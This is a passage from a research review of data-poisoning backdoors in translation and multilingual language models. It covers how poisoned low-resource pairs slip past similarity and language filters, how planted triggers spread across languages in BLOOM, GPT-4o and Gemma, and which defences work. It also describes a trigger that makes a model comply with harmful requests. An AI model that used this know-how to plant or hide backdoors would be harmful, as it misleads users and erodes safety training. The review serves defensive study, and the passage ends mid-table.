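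Each trigger was a word, name or number, and the planted behaviour was a particular mistranslation. In one of the eight cases, the model was meant to translate the Indonesian word for "slingshot" as "snowfall". For each trigger, the team collected 100 Wikipedia sentences containing it, ran them through the model and counted the translations that contained the planted word.

The experiment used three kinds of poisoned data. The first added words at random to real sentence pairs, without regard for grammar. The second replaced a correct translation with a wrong one. The third consisted of Indonesian–English pairs labeled as Malay–Javanese.

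### How a similarity filter scores a pair

Builders of translation datasets can run a check that ordinary web text doesn't allow, which is to compare the two halves of a pair. Wang and colleagues used LASER, a multilingual encoder like those in some quality filters. Herold, Rosendahl and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Various Types of Noise for Neural Machine Translation*, explain that LASER learned from translation without any label for the input language, so a sentence and its translation should get nearly the same vector. The filter scores a pair like this:

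score(f, e) = 2k cos(f, e) / (Σ cos(f, e′) + Σ cos(f′, e))

Here f and e are the vectors of the two sentences, and cos measures how similar they are. The first sum covers the k sentences in the other language that are closest to f, and the second covers the k closest to e. Dividing by these sums corrects for sentences that resemble almost everything. For example, if two sentences have a similarity of 0.8 and their similarities to their nearest neighbours average 0.6, the pair scores 1.33. If that average is also 0.8, the pair scores 1, because the two sentences are no closer to each other than to their neighbours.

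*NusaMT-7B* (2024), on translation for small Indonesian languages, kept pairs that scored above 1.09 and had a language identification score above 0.9. The 1.09 threshold is slightly stricter than the 1.06 used for NLLB, Meta's 200-language translation project.

The two filters complement each other, because an encoder that maps all languages into the same space can't detect when a sentence is in the wrong one. Herold and colleagues tested LASER on German–English data in which half the pairs were defective, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. LASER detected wrong-language sentences with an accuracy of 51% to 54%, compared with 96% to 97% for a language identifier. When one side was a copy of the other, LASER's accuracy fell to about 15%, because it rates identical sentences as maximally similar.

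### What the two filters caught

Wang and colleagues ranked the data with each filter and removed the lowest-scoring 20%. A filter that couldn't distinguish poison from ordinary text would keep 80% of both, so 80% retention is the baseline. The table also shows how likely the filter was to remove a poisoned pair, compared with an average pair.

| Kind of poison | Kept by language identification | Relative chance of removal | Kept by similarity filter | Relative chance of removal |
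|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random insertion | 76.1% | 1.2 | 90.7% | 0.5 |
| Wrong translation | 99.9% | 0.01 | 97.1% | 0.15 |
| Wrong languages | 50.7% | 2.5 | 99.99% | under 0.001 |

The language filter removed 24% of the randomly inserted poison, close to the 20% it would remove of any data, so it barely detected this kind of poison. It removed 49% of the wrong-language poison, about two and a half times the normal rate, and the team therefore considers that kind less practical for an attacker. About 520 of the 1,024 wrong-language pairs would still get through.

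The other four retention rates are above 80%, which means that the filters kept a larger share of the poison than of the ordinary data. Wang and colleagues attribute the high language scores of the wrong-translation poison to the amount of noise in the real Malay–Javanese pairs. A filter that ranks pairs against one another removes the worst first, and much of the worst data here was genuine web text. The same poison would presumably rank lower in a cleaner corpus.

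### Comparison with larger languages

To find out whether a high-resource pair is better protected, the team cut the Indonesian–English data to the size of the Malay–Javanese data and added the random-insertion poison to it too. The insertions raised similarity scores in Malay–Javanese but not in Indonesian–English. The team did not isolate the cause. An encoder that represents Javanese poorly might fail to lower the scores of damaged sentences, but that alone wouldn't explain why the scores rose.

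Herold and colleagues found a similar gap with accidental damage. LASER detected scrambled word order with 62% accuracy in German–English but only 50% to 53% in Khmer–English, which is close to guessing. However, it detected mismatched sentences with 72% accuracy in both language pairs.

Carefully made poisoned data can also pass filters in high-resource languages. In *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning*, Xu and colleagues (2020) planted mistranslations in copies of German and English news pages. A standard extraction program on strict settings kept 35.2% of them, compared with 42.3% of clean pairs. The low-resource pair may therefore mainly help careless attackers, but the evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues tried only random insertion in the high-resource pair.

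The similarity filter barely covers some languages. *Quality or Quantity?* (2024) reports that LASER-3, a later version, supported only 3 of the 11 languages of the Americas in the study, and the team suspected that its scores were unreliable even for those. In *Improving the quality of Web-mined Parallel Corpora of Low-Resource Languages*, Fernando, Ranathunga and de Silva (2025) found that three encoders each ranked a different kind of junk near the top for Sinhala and Tamil. Simple rules and a language identifier removed some of it. Training an encoder on the language seems to matter a lot. In *Critical Learning Periods*, Chimoto, Gala and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier comparison in which two such encoders did well on low-resource data if their training had included the languages.

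Developers may also filter low-resource languages more loosely on purpose. When Alastruey and colleagues produced machine-translated training data, they kept about 30 million of 100 million sentences in the largest languages and 70 million of 100 million in low-resource languages. A filter that can't recognise poisoned sentences keeps them at roughly the same rate as other sentences, and in this dataset that rate was more than twice as high for the low-resource languages.

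### From Malay–Javanese to Indonesian–English

The planted mistranslations appeared in 13% to 20% of the Indonesian–English test sentences. The table gives attack success rates for models trained from scratch on all 1,024 poisoned pairs, including those the filters would have removed.

| Direction | Random insertion | Wrong translation | Wrong languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malay to Javanese (poisoned) | 17.7% | 39.8% | 27.4% |
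| Indonesian to Javanese | 22.1% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
| Malay to English | 4.8% | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Malay to Indonesian | 3.1% | 8.8% | 1.6% |
| Indonesian to English | 13.8% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

The highest Indonesian–English figure, which the paper's abstract highlights, is weak evidence of cross-lingual transfer because the poison behind it was Indonesian–English text mislabeled as Malay–Javanese. The 13% to 14% for the other two kinds of poison is a better estimate of transfer. But even those kinds contained the Indonesian trigger and the planted English word, so the model had been trained on the exact link it later reproduced.

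The paper's main table has no success rate for a clean model. This hardly matters for "snowfall", but another planted word, "new", could easily appear in a translation by chance.

The averages also cover a wide range of success rates. In a larger test with 4,096 poisoned pairs, the Indonesian–English success rate was 32% for nouns used in Indonesian but not in Malay, 19% for nouns shared by both languages, and 0.3% when the planted behaviour added something to a number. Wang and colleagues think that clean examples of a trigger elsewhere in the corpus counteract the poison. Xu and colleagues had likewise found common phrases harder to attack in German–English. Two words in the main test don't exist in Malay and count only towards the Indonesian rows of the table, so those rows aren't strictly comparable with the Malay ones.

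As the team added poisoned pairs, the attack's success rate rose in the two translation directions into Javanese but stayed at about 20% to 30% in the others. Sampling every language pair equally during training, which repeats the pairs with the least data most often, gave the highest success rates in Malay–Javanese and Malay–English but the lowest in Indonesian–English. Repeating scarce text may therefore strengthen a backdoor in translations from the poisoned source language, including into English, but not in translations from a related language.

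Ordinary quality tests would probably miss the backdoor. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations, the clean model scored 33.7 in Indonesian–English and the poisoned ones scored between 33.6 and 33.9. A native speaker who rated 50 English–Indonesian translations gave the clean model 7.4 out of 10 for accuracy and a poisoned one 7.1. The wrong-language poison was the exception, lowering the Malay–Javanese BLEU score from 16.0 to 11.2. A developer who tested that direction separately might notice the drop, but an average over all 30 directions would hide it.

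### Spelling, script and the Tamil test

Wang and colleagues explain the transfer by shared vocabulary. The model uses one list of word pieces for all six languages, so a word with the same spelling in Malay and Indonesian is the same item to the model. They write the probability of a translation as

p(t | s, c, l)

where t is the translated word, s is the source word, c is its context and l is a tag that identifies the language. Normally the context and the tag help the model choose the right translation. With enough poison, the source word gains influence, and the model may learn to ignore the other two. It then produces the planted word wherever it meets the trigger, whatever the language.

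If this is right, a trigger in a script that only one language uses should affect only translations from that language. The team tested this by planting random-insertion poison in the Tamil–Javanese data, with triggers mostly in Tamil script. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time in Tamil–Javanese, about 62% of the time from Tamil into English and into Indonesian, and never in English–Indonesian.

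The zero is almost inevitable, since an English sentence doesn't contain Tamil words. But it does show that the model linked the planted text to a spelling rather than a meaning, because the Tamil word for "vaccine" set off the backdoor and the English word did not. One trigger in the Tamil set was the number 62, which looks the same in every language in the experiment. In one of the team's examples, the model translated an English sentence about 62 years into Javanese with the number 62,300.

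The Tamil test doesn't isolate the effect of script. Tamil also belongs to a different language family from Malay and Indonesian, and Tamil–Javanese has only about 70,000 sentence pairs. Planting the same poison in Tamil words spelled with Latin letters would help separate the effect of script from these other two factors.

### How far the result extends

In the main test, the trigger was an Indonesian word and the output language was English. The backdoor would therefore affect English readers who rely on translations from Indonesian, or from Tamil in the second test. The experiment did not show that someone typing English could set off a backdoor planted in another language's own words.

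Wang and colleagues concede that Malay–Javanese only simulates a low-resource pair, because data for truly scarce pairs is hard to obtain. Alastruey and colleagues call a language low-resource if it has between 40,000 and 1 million parallel documents. Javanese appears in 5.14 million sentence pairs here, so it would probably count as mid-resource by that definition, though documents and sentence pairs may not match exactly as units. The experiment also covers only six languages, which is few for a modern system, and four of them belong to the same family.

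The model is also of an older type, in which one part of the network reads the source sentence and another writes the translation. Most chatbots instead use a single network that continues a text. The team preferred the older design because it was then better at low-resource translation. Alastruey and colleagues have since built translation systems of both types on top of Llama 3, one of them covering 1,600 languages, but did not test them for backdoors.

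The similarity results don't apply to general web corpora, where a document has no translation to compare it with. The language identification results are more relevant, since web pipelines use similar classifiers. But those pipelines usually apply a fixed threshold to whole documents, which may remove much more or much less than the lowest 20% of sentence pairs.

Nobody appears to have published a replication since 2024, or a defence designed for poison in low-resource translation data. The closest earlier defence is in Wang, He and colleagues (2022), *Foiling Training-Time Attacks on Neural Machine Translation Systems*. It uses an alignment tool and a language model to find words that don't belong together in a sentence pair, and it reduced the success of various attacks by up to 89%. The same group noted in 2024 that such defences need a good language model, which few low-resource languages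 have. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) describes a way to remove backdoors from a trained model, tested on English–German translation among other tasks. It needs clean examples, which are harder to guarantee in a language that few people can check.

Further training on clean data may be a simpler remedy. Xu and colleagues found that it made poison from an earlier training stage ineffective in their German–English system. But clean training gave little protection when it came before the poison. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing translation model on the poisoned corpus, random-insertion poison still succeeded 13.1% of the time in Indonesian–English, compared with 13.8% in the model trained from scratch. All five members of Wang's team later worked on the study of chat models by He and colleagues.

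## Fine-tuning experiments on backdoors that cross languages

A backdoor planted in one language's fine-tuning data can also work in English, though how often this happened in published experiments ranged from never to almost always. Three studies tested at least eleven models in total, but none of the studies poisoned data in a truly low-resource language. In the closest tests, backdoors planted in poorly covered languages rarely spread to English in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but in GPT-4o, a much stronger model, backdoors planted in almost any language spread to the others.

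### Twelve languages in BLOOM

He and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies. They fine-tuned the 7.1-billion-parameter version of BLOOM on instructions and answers in six European and six Asian languages, with 5,000 examples in each. They poisoned 1,000 examples in one language at a time, which was 20% of that language's examples and 1.7% of the whole set.

The trigger was the sentence "I like this topic" at the end of an instruction. The team translated it into the language of each prompt, so a test in English used an English sentence that had never appeared with a planted answer in training. This is a stricter test of transfer than the translation experiment, where the poison contained the words that later set off the backdoor.

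The team planted four behaviours in separate models: a fixed hateful sentence in English, a polite refusal in English, a refusal in the user's own language, and an answer that mentions the defunct airline Pan American Airways. The table shows how often each appeared in English when the poisoned data was in another language.

| Poisoned language | Hateful sentence | Refusal in English | Refusal in user's language | Airline's name |
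|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7.3% | 82.5% | 51.3% | 13.7% |
| Portuguese | 1.2% | 40.7% | 55.5% | 0.3% |
| Indonesian | 12.0% | 52.2% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Vietnamese | 49.2% | 59.7% | 27.5% | 0.0% |
| Chinese | 74.3% | 65.3% | 46.5% | 6.3% |
| Spanish and Indonesian | 95.0% | 99.8% | 88.8% | 99.8% |

The hateful-sentence rates for Portuguese and Indonesian are uncertain. A later table in the paper gives 1.2% for Indonesian, and the rest of that row nearly matches the row labeled Portuguese in the main figure, so someone probably mixed up the labels.

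Transfer depended on the behaviour at least as much as on the language. When the poisoned examples were in Vietnamese, the backdoor produced a refusal in English more than half the time but never produced the airline's name. The third behaviour is probably the cleanest test of transfer, because the planted answers for the first two were in English whatever the language of the instruction. It appeared on 28% to 56% of English prompts.

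BLOOM's developers had not included German, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Thai in its pretraining data, and He and colleagues think this is why backdoors rarely spread to those languages. The same five languages can also serve as a rough stand-in for low-resource languages on the poisoned side. The hateful-sentence backdoor worked almost perfectly within German, Japanese, Korean and Thai, at 99.8% or more. It reached English on 0.7% of prompts from German, 1.5% from Japanese, 3.3% from Korean and 0.0% from Thai. (The labelling problem affects Russian too.)

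These figures support the conjecture that a model's low proficiency in a language can keep a backdoor planted in that language from working in others. They are far from proof, since Spanish was well represented in BLOOM's pretraining and a backdoor planted in Spanish still worked in English only 7.3% of the time.

### Poison in two languages at once

Poisoning a second language had a large effect. With 20% of both the Portuguese and the Vietnamese examples poisoned, the hateful sentence appeared on 98.5% of English prompts and on 71.3% of prompts on average across languages, or 65.5% excluding the two poisoned languages. However, it appeared on only 1.3% of Thai prompts and on no German ones.

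Poisoning two languages also doubles the number of poisoned examples, but that doesn't explain the jump. When the team poisoned only 5% of the Spanish and 5% of the Indonesian data, 500 examples in all, the average for the hateful sentence across all twelve languages still exceeded 40%. Even if both poisoned languages scored 100%, the other ten must have averaged at least 28%. When only Spanish was poisoned, with 1,000 examples, the average in the other eleven languages was 3%.

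One possible explanation is that a model poisoned only in Spanish can memorise the Spanish sentence. If sentences in two unrelated languages lead to the same response, their shared meaning may be easier to learn, and an English sentence with that meaning could then trigger the response too.

A further test used a less even mix of data, with 25,000 examples each in English and Chinese and 5,000 in each of the other ten languages. The backdoor worked on 0.7% of English prompts when only the Spanish data was poisoned and on 0.8% when only the Indonesian data was. When both were poisoned, it worked on 95.0%, the same rate as with equal amounts of data in each language. The extra clean English examples did not lower this rate, which suggests that a backdoor can spread to English even from languages that make up a small share of the data.

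However, this requires an attacker to get poisoned data into two languages. A developer with one poorly checked language may therefore be safer than a developer with several, at least from behaviours like these.

### GPT-4o

He and colleagues also fine-tuned two OpenAI models through its fine-tuning service, mainly to plant refusals in the user's language. Poisoned training data in French made GPT-4o refuse 99.5% of prompts, averaged over the 12 languages, and poisoned data in Chinese made it refuse 99.7%. For English prompts alone, the rates were 99.0% and 97.7%, respectively.

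The set-up favoured the attack more than the BLOOM experiment had. The team fine-tuned each model only on the poisoned language, so poison made up 20% of the data instead of 1.7%, and there were no clean examples in other languages to counteract it. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference between BLOOM and GPT-4o comes from the model.

The comparison between the two OpenAI models is fairer because they received the same treatment. Thai poison spread to other languages on only 3.7% of prompts on average in GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 95.0% in GPT-4o. The team suspects that GPT-3.5 Turbo had seen too little Thai. For English poison, the average rose from 70.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 97.0% in GPT-4o.

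GPT-4o also responded to reworded triggers. The average refusal rate stayed above 95% for each of four paraphrases, such as "This topic really interests me." The team concluded that the model had learned the meaning of the trigger, whereas in the translation experiment the backdoor depended on the spelling of a word. The model also refused almost every time when the trigger was any instruction about sports or any mention of Barack Obama.

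The team tested GPT-4o with low-resource languages only as reply languages. It wrote instructions in the language it had poisoned, either French or Chinese, and asked for replies in 26 languages, including Hausa, Lao, Somali and Yoruba. The model refused at least 98% of the time for every requested language except Yoruba, where the rate was 95.7% when French was poisoned and 88.7% when Chinese was poisoned.

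In that test the trigger was in the poisoned language, so the model only had to express a learned refusal in Yoruba. Someone who plants Yoruba text to affect English speakers instead needs the model to learn the trigger from Yoruba and recognise it in English, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether that happens.

The GPT-4o version tested dates from August 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced it. If transfer across languages keeps growing with model ability, the newest models could be more vulnerable, but they may also have safeguards that the 2024 models lacked.

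### A toxicity classifier with a one-word trigger

In *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!*, Beniwal, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained models to rate how toxic a sentence is on a four-level scale. They used 4,000 training sentences in each of six languages: English, German, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi. They poisoned the data so that the models learned to call a harmless sentence toxic if it contained a trigger word.

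The clearest results are for the meaningless trigger "cf" with 800 poisoned sentences, which make up 3.3% of all the data and 20% of the data in the poisoned language. The table shows the attack success rate in English.

| Poisoned language | Gemma 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.8% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Italian | 97.8% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Portuguese | 86.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
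| German | 46.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Hindi | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |

In Gemma, a backdoor planted with poisoned Spanish data almost always transferred to English. One planted with Hindi data almost never did, even though it worked on 86.6% of Hindi sentences. A backdoor planted with English data transferred to Hindi 92.6% of the time. The direction that matters for low-resource languages is transfer from them into English, and a high average across language pairs can hide how rarely that happens.

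The team calls Hindi a low-resource setting at one point, though Hindi has much more text on the web than most languages with that label. It leaves a proper study of low- and medium-resource languages to future work. The near-zero result held at all three amounts of poison the team tried with this trigger in Gemma.

The 92.6% rate also depended on spelling, falling to 0.4% when the Hindi trigger was written in Devanagari, Hindi's usual script. Beniwal and colleagues conclude that transfer doesn't depend on script, because average scores for the two spellings differ by less than 1%. But the two sets of results differ only on Hindi test sentences, so an average over all six languages is a poor way to detect the effect. As in the Tamil translation test, the model seems to have learned a string of characters rather than its meaning.

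### Averages that include the poisoned language

A shorter version of the same study, *Char-mander Buse mBackdoor!* (Beniwal, Panda and Singh, 2025), gives average transfer rates of 71.6% for Gemma, 18.4% for Llama and 13.5% for Aya. These averages include results in the poisoned language itself, which are high whether or not anything transfers. Recalculating them from the 30 pairs of different languages gives this:

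| Model | Published average | Average without same-language results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 71.6% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 10.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5% | 1.2% |

For Gemma the correction is minor. For Aya, it removes nearly all of the apparent transfer.

The longer version tests 13 triggers and gives cross-lingual transfer rates of 66.8%, 54.3% and 41.4% for the same three models. These rates match the sum of each model's averages for three language families, not their mean. Dividing by three gives about 22%, 18% and 14%, which still include same-language results. For example, Aya's average is 15.2% when the poisoned data is in Hindi and the trigger is "cf", but this comes from 88.2% in Hindi and no more than 1% in any other language.

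Gemma's results are also unstable. As the poison increased from 2.5% to 3.3% and then 4.2% of the data, the rate from Spanish to English rose from 49.4% to 98.8% and then fell to zero. The average over all pairs of different languages rose from 58% to 66% and then fell to 14%. More poison should not make a backdoor disappear, so something else probably changed between runs. Beniwal and colleagues tried several learning rates, batch sizes and training lengths, which may partly explain the instability.

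Some of the high rates come from a broken classifier, which can easily give the attacker's answer by accident, rather than from a working backdoor. When Gemma was trained on poisoned Italian data with the German word "schuhe" ("shoes") as the trigger, the backdoor appeared to carry over to English 82.4% of the time. But that model rated only 28.4% of ordinary English sentences correctly, barely better than picking one of the four levels at random.

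Given these problems, the experiments show only that a backdoor can cross from one European language to another in Gemma under some training settings, and that it hardly crossed at all in Aya with most triggers.

### A re-test with no transfer

In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a simplified version of the BLOOM experiment on newer but smaller models, Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion). They fine-tuned the models on 6,000 examples, split equally between English, Chinese and French. They added a mention of McDonald's to 200 of the 2,000 answers in one language, either English or Chinese. In one version of the data they inserted the mention at random, and in another they had GPT-5.1 rewrite the answer around it.

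The planted phrase never appeared in an unpoisoned language in any of the 24 results, which covered three models, two poisoned languages, two ways of writing the poison and two test languages for each. The team contrasts this 0% rate with the rates above 90% in BLOOM and GPT-4o.

The zeros are weak evidence against transfer, mainly because the English poison barely worked in English. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the phrase appeared in two of 300 English answers (0.7%) with random insertion and in three of 300 (1.0%) with the rewritten text. Even if it had appeared at the same rates in French, there would have been about a 5% to 12% chance of seeing it in none of the answers to 300 French prompts.

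The Chinese poison worked better in Chinese than the English poison did in English, so its zeros are stronger evidence that the backdoor doesn't cross languages. But each planted phrase was in the same language as its poison, and a model answering an English question is unlikely to write a Chinese phrase, even if it has learned to mention the restaurant in general. He et al. avoided this problem by using the same English brand name in every language.

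Li and colleagues also do not describe a trigger for this test. If there was none, a model that copied its training data would mention McDonald's in at most about a tenth of its answers, so a low rate would be unsurprising.

The BLOOM rates of around 90% came from poisoning two languages, whereas Li and colleagues poisoned one, so those rates are not the right comparison. The closest BLOOM results are for the airline's name, the hardest of the four behaviours to transfer from a single language. Poisoning the English data produced it on 49.3% of Chinese prompts and 4.0% of French prompts. Poisoning the Chinese data produced it on 6.3% of English prompts and no French prompts. Only the 49.3% rate differs strikingly from the re-test.

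### Whether multilingual ability explains the differences

The experiments differ in so many ways that their headline rates can't settle which factor matters most.

| Experiment | Model size | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples | Share of all data | Rate in English, one other language poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, BLOOM | 7.1 billion | Translated sentence | Hateful sentence, refusal or brand name | 1,000 | 1.7% | 0% to 82.5% |
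| He and colleagues, GPT-4o | Not public | Translated sentence | Refusal | 1,000 | 20% | 97.7% and 99.0% (Chinese and French) |
| Beniwal and colleagues | 7 to 8 billion | The same word in every language | Wrong toxicity rating | 800 | 3.3% | 0% to 98.8% |
| Li and colleagues | 1 to 4 billion | None described | Restaurant's name | 200 | 3.3% | 0% |

He et al. argue that models with stronger multilingual ability are more vulnerable to these attacks, and Li et al. suggest that their own small models were not multilingual enough for the backdoor to transfer between languages. This is plausible, because a model that treats a Thai sentence and its English translation as nearly the same should also be more likely to treat a Thai trigger and an English trigger as the same.

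The best evidence that backdoors transfer across languages more readily in more capable models is the increase in attack success from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, especially for Thai. Tests on four sizes of BLOOM also support this, since vulnerability rose from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. When the backdoor triggered refusals in the user's language, the largest version's average success rate was almost twice the smallest's. That average includes the poisoned languages, so some of the increase could come from larger models learning the backdoor better rather than transferring it better to other languages.

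Other results fit less well. Aya Expanse was designed to be multilingual, but it showed almost no transfer with the "cf" trigger. Gemma showed a lot in the same study, although without poisoning it was the least accurate of the three models at the toxicity task, scoring 64.8% in English compared with about 86% for the other two. Gemma also stood out in the tests by He and colleagues, where it averaged 95% over 12 languages in three of the four attacks and scored higher than BLOOM in all four. Two teams found Gemma unusually vulnerable using different tasks and triggers, which suggests that something specific to the model matters as well as its general ability.

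Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are not really further counterexamples, although both beat Gemma on public benchmarks and averaged under 12% for the hateful sentence and the English refusal. That average includes the poisoned languages, so these models mostly failed to learn the behaviour at all. Llama 3 tended to produce hateful or refusing replies in the user's language instead of English, which the original scoring missed. Qwen2.5 answered in the language of the prompt rather than in English. Neither model fell as far behind when the planted refusal was in the user's language.

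A model's overall ability therefore seems to help backdoors transfer between languages, but doesn't determine whether they do. Its ability in the poisoned language may be a better predictor, since Thai poison stayed in Thai in BLOOM and GPT-3.5 Turbo but spread to other languages in GPT-4o. If so, a model at little risk from Yoruba poison today could be at more risk after its developers improve its Yoruba.

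The choice of trigger also affects how well a backdoor transfers between languages. When He and colleagues kept the trigger sentence in English for every language, the average success rate in BLOOM exceeded 95% for three of the four behaviours, about 35 percentage points higher than with translated triggers. Names, numbers and web addresses often look the same across languages, so an attacker might not need the model to translate anything. But using the same trigger in every language doesn't guarantee transfer, since "cf" hardly transferred in Aya.

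A trigger based on subject matter may transfer to other languages better than a fixed sentence. When the Spanish and Indonesian data were poisoned and any sports instruction served as the trigger, the model produced the hateful sentence for 91.0% of English prompts and 78.0% of German ones. The German rate had been zero with the trigger sentence. The two tests used different sets of prompts, so the comparison is approximate.

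### Defences

He et al. tested four defences on the BLOOM model with poisoned training data in Spanish and Indonesian. ONION deletes prompt words that a language model flags as out of place. Clean fine-tuning trains the model further on harmless data, in this case with two passes over 6,000 examples, 500 in each language. BEEAR alters the model's internal representations to cancel the backdoor. CleanGen compares the model's output during generation with that of a second, trusted model, and intervenes where the two differ suspiciously. The table gives the success rate of the hateful-sentence attack.

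| Defence | Average over 12 languages | English only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 95.0% |
| ONION | 51.9% | 73.5% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 53.9% | 74.8% |
| BEEAR | 54.7% | 77.8% |
| CleanGen | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ONION's average excludes Chinese, for which the team has no result. Without a defense, the rate over the same 11 languages was 58.8%, so ONION lowered it by about 7 points rather than 10.

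The first three defences worked better in English than the averages suggest, but an English user who typed the trigger would still have got the hateful sentence about three times in four. Clean fine-tuning hardly helped against refusals in English, lowering the rate on English prompts from 99.8% to 93.5%.

CleanGen stopped the hateful sentence in every language, and the English refusals in nearly all cases. It needs a clean reference model, a requirement the team considers unrealistic. Developers often take such models from public repositories and can't be sure nobody has tampered with them, and a developer who already had a trustworthy model would have less reason to train on doubtful data. When the team deliberately used a reference model with a different backdoor, CleanGen still blocked the first backdoor but let the reference model's backdoor behaviour through on 55% to 61% of prompts.

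The objection may be a little too strong, because a developer could keep an older or weaker model, trained on vetted data, for comparison. But the comparison would work only if the two models had not been trained on the same poisoned data, which is harder to ensure if both learned a low-resource language from the same few websites.

ONION's uneven results also matter for low-resource languages, because a defence that works on the user's prompt needs good tools for the user's language, not for the poisoned one. In BLOOM, ONION was most effective in English and French and had little effect in most other languages. In GPT-4o with Chinese poison, it cut the refusal rate from 97.7% to 58.0% on English prompts, but only from 99.3% to 96.7% on Russian prompts. If poison from a small language surfaces in English, developers can at least use English tools against it there, but speakers of the small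 language would not have that protection.

ONION flags words that seem out of place, so it is better suited to detecting an added trigger sentence than a trigger that is the topic of a normal question. Even with the trigger sentence, GPT-4o still refused 83% to 89% of prompts on average after ONION was applied.

### Loss of safety training without a trigger

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can weaken those refusals for every user, even without a backdoor. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can also do this.

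Another of their tests shows how a planted trigger can combine with a general loss of safety. They fine-tuned models on 440 examples, 20 of which taught the model to comply with harmful requests that began with a long Shakespearean quotation. The base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama then complied with 96% of harmful requests with the quotation and 10% without it. The team tried to repair the model by training it on 50 examples of refusing harmful requests, but afterward it complied with 100% of requests both with and without the quotation. In the safety-trained version of Qwen, the same repair reduced compliance with requests that began with the quotation from 56% to 6%.

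Neither result shows whether safety lost through training in one language is also lost in another. The three cross-lingual studies planted hateful output, refusals, brand names and wrong toxicity ratings, but none measured whether poison in one language made a model more willing to help with dangerous requests in English. A refusal that spreads to 26 languages is poor evidence on this point, because learning to refuse more is different from learning to refuse less. Models have usually been trained extensively to refuse, so a backdoor that adds refusals may be easier to learn than one that removes them.

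Harmful training data in a low-resource language such as Yoruba could weaken a model's refusals in that language alone or in English too. Weaker refusals in Yoruba would be a safety problem, including for requests translated into it, but only an effect on English would be the transfer at issue here. To test for it, an experiment would need to fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmful examples in Yoruba alone, then measure its refusals in English. It would also need a control model fine-tuned on an equal amount of harmless Yoruba data, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by itself.

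### Fine-tuning doses and web-scale pretraining

These experiments also used a far higher concentration of poisoned data than anyone could easily plant on the web. In the BLOOM experiment, 1.7% of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. No small language could supply that share of a pretraining corpus. For the first Apertus models, which were trained on 15 trillion tokens, it would be 255 billion tokens, but all the languages outside the 40 largest together supplied only about 140 billion.

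The attack looks much more achievable when measured by the number of poisoned examples. A thousand examples, or the 500 that worked in two languages at once, are not so different from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed in pretraining. But their result concerned a backdoor that models learned and used in the same language. None of these studies checked whether the number of examples needed for transfer also stays constant as the clean data grows, and the test with uneven data only went up to 100,000 examples in total.

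Poisoned text from the web is also followed by much more training, which may weaken the backdoor. In BLOOM, the hateful-sentence backdoor mostly persisted through clean fine-tuning, which suggests some durability, but that fine-tuning used only 6,000 examples and followed heavy poisoning.

On the other hand, fine-tuning experiments may underestimate the effect of poisoning during pretraining. A model learns most of what it knows about a language in pretraining, so poisoned data at that stage could become part of how the model links the language to English, an effect that fine-tuning experiments cannot detect.

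Planting backdoors in pretraining is expensive, and *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) notes that most research on backdoors in language models still relies on fine-tuning. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of open French–English models, calls poisoning over trillions of tokens largely unexplored. Its developers planted harmless three-word Latin triggers in the pretraining data that make the models switch from English to French or German. The triggers work often enough that other researchers now use the models to study backdoors. But because the planted behaviour is the language switch itself, the models can't show whether something learned from text in a small language would surface in English. Researchers could test that directly by planting a harmless false fact only in the Swahili pages of a pretraining dataset, then asking the trained model about it in English.

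## Evidence from inside multilingual models on why transfer varies

In the fine-tuning experiments, some backdoors transferred to English almost every time and others never did. Studies of the internals of multilingual models suggest one reason. What a model learns in one language seems to transfer to another mainly when the model represents the two languages similarly. This similarity is generally weaker for languages with little training data, so poisoned data in the languages with the weakest filters may also be the least likely to affect other languages. This last point is an inference that no published experiment has tested.

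### A shared region in the middle layers

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token and passes those vectors to the next layer. In a common account, the early layers turn the words of a particular language into something closer to their meaning, the middle layers process that meaning in a form largely shared between languages, and the late layers turn the result back into words. If this is right, poisoned training data that changes the shared middle layers should affect every language that passes through them, while poisoned data that changes only the layers handling one language should affect only that language.

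In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) tested this account on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They gave the models the same questions in English, Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean, and compared the vectors at each layer. The languages formed separate clusters in the first layers, moved closer together in the middle layers and separated again in the last ones. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout, while Japanese and Korean never fully merged with it. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used a different method and reports the same three phases in a smaller Llama model.

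Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the neurons that move text into the shared region. Each neuron adds a fixed vector v to the token's vector x, multiplied by the strength a with which the neuron fires. They scored each neuron like this:

score = average over sentences of [cos(x + a·v, C) − cos(x, C)]

Here C is the centre of the shared region, and cos measures similarity. A neuron scores highly if it pushes sentences towards the centre. The researchers switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for each language, about 0.2% of the total. Translations of the same sentence were then hardly more similar than unrelated sentences, especially in Japanese and Korean.

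They also tested Llama 3 on factual questions that it had previously answered fairly well. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Language | Score before | Change without the 1,000 neurons | Change without 1,000 random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
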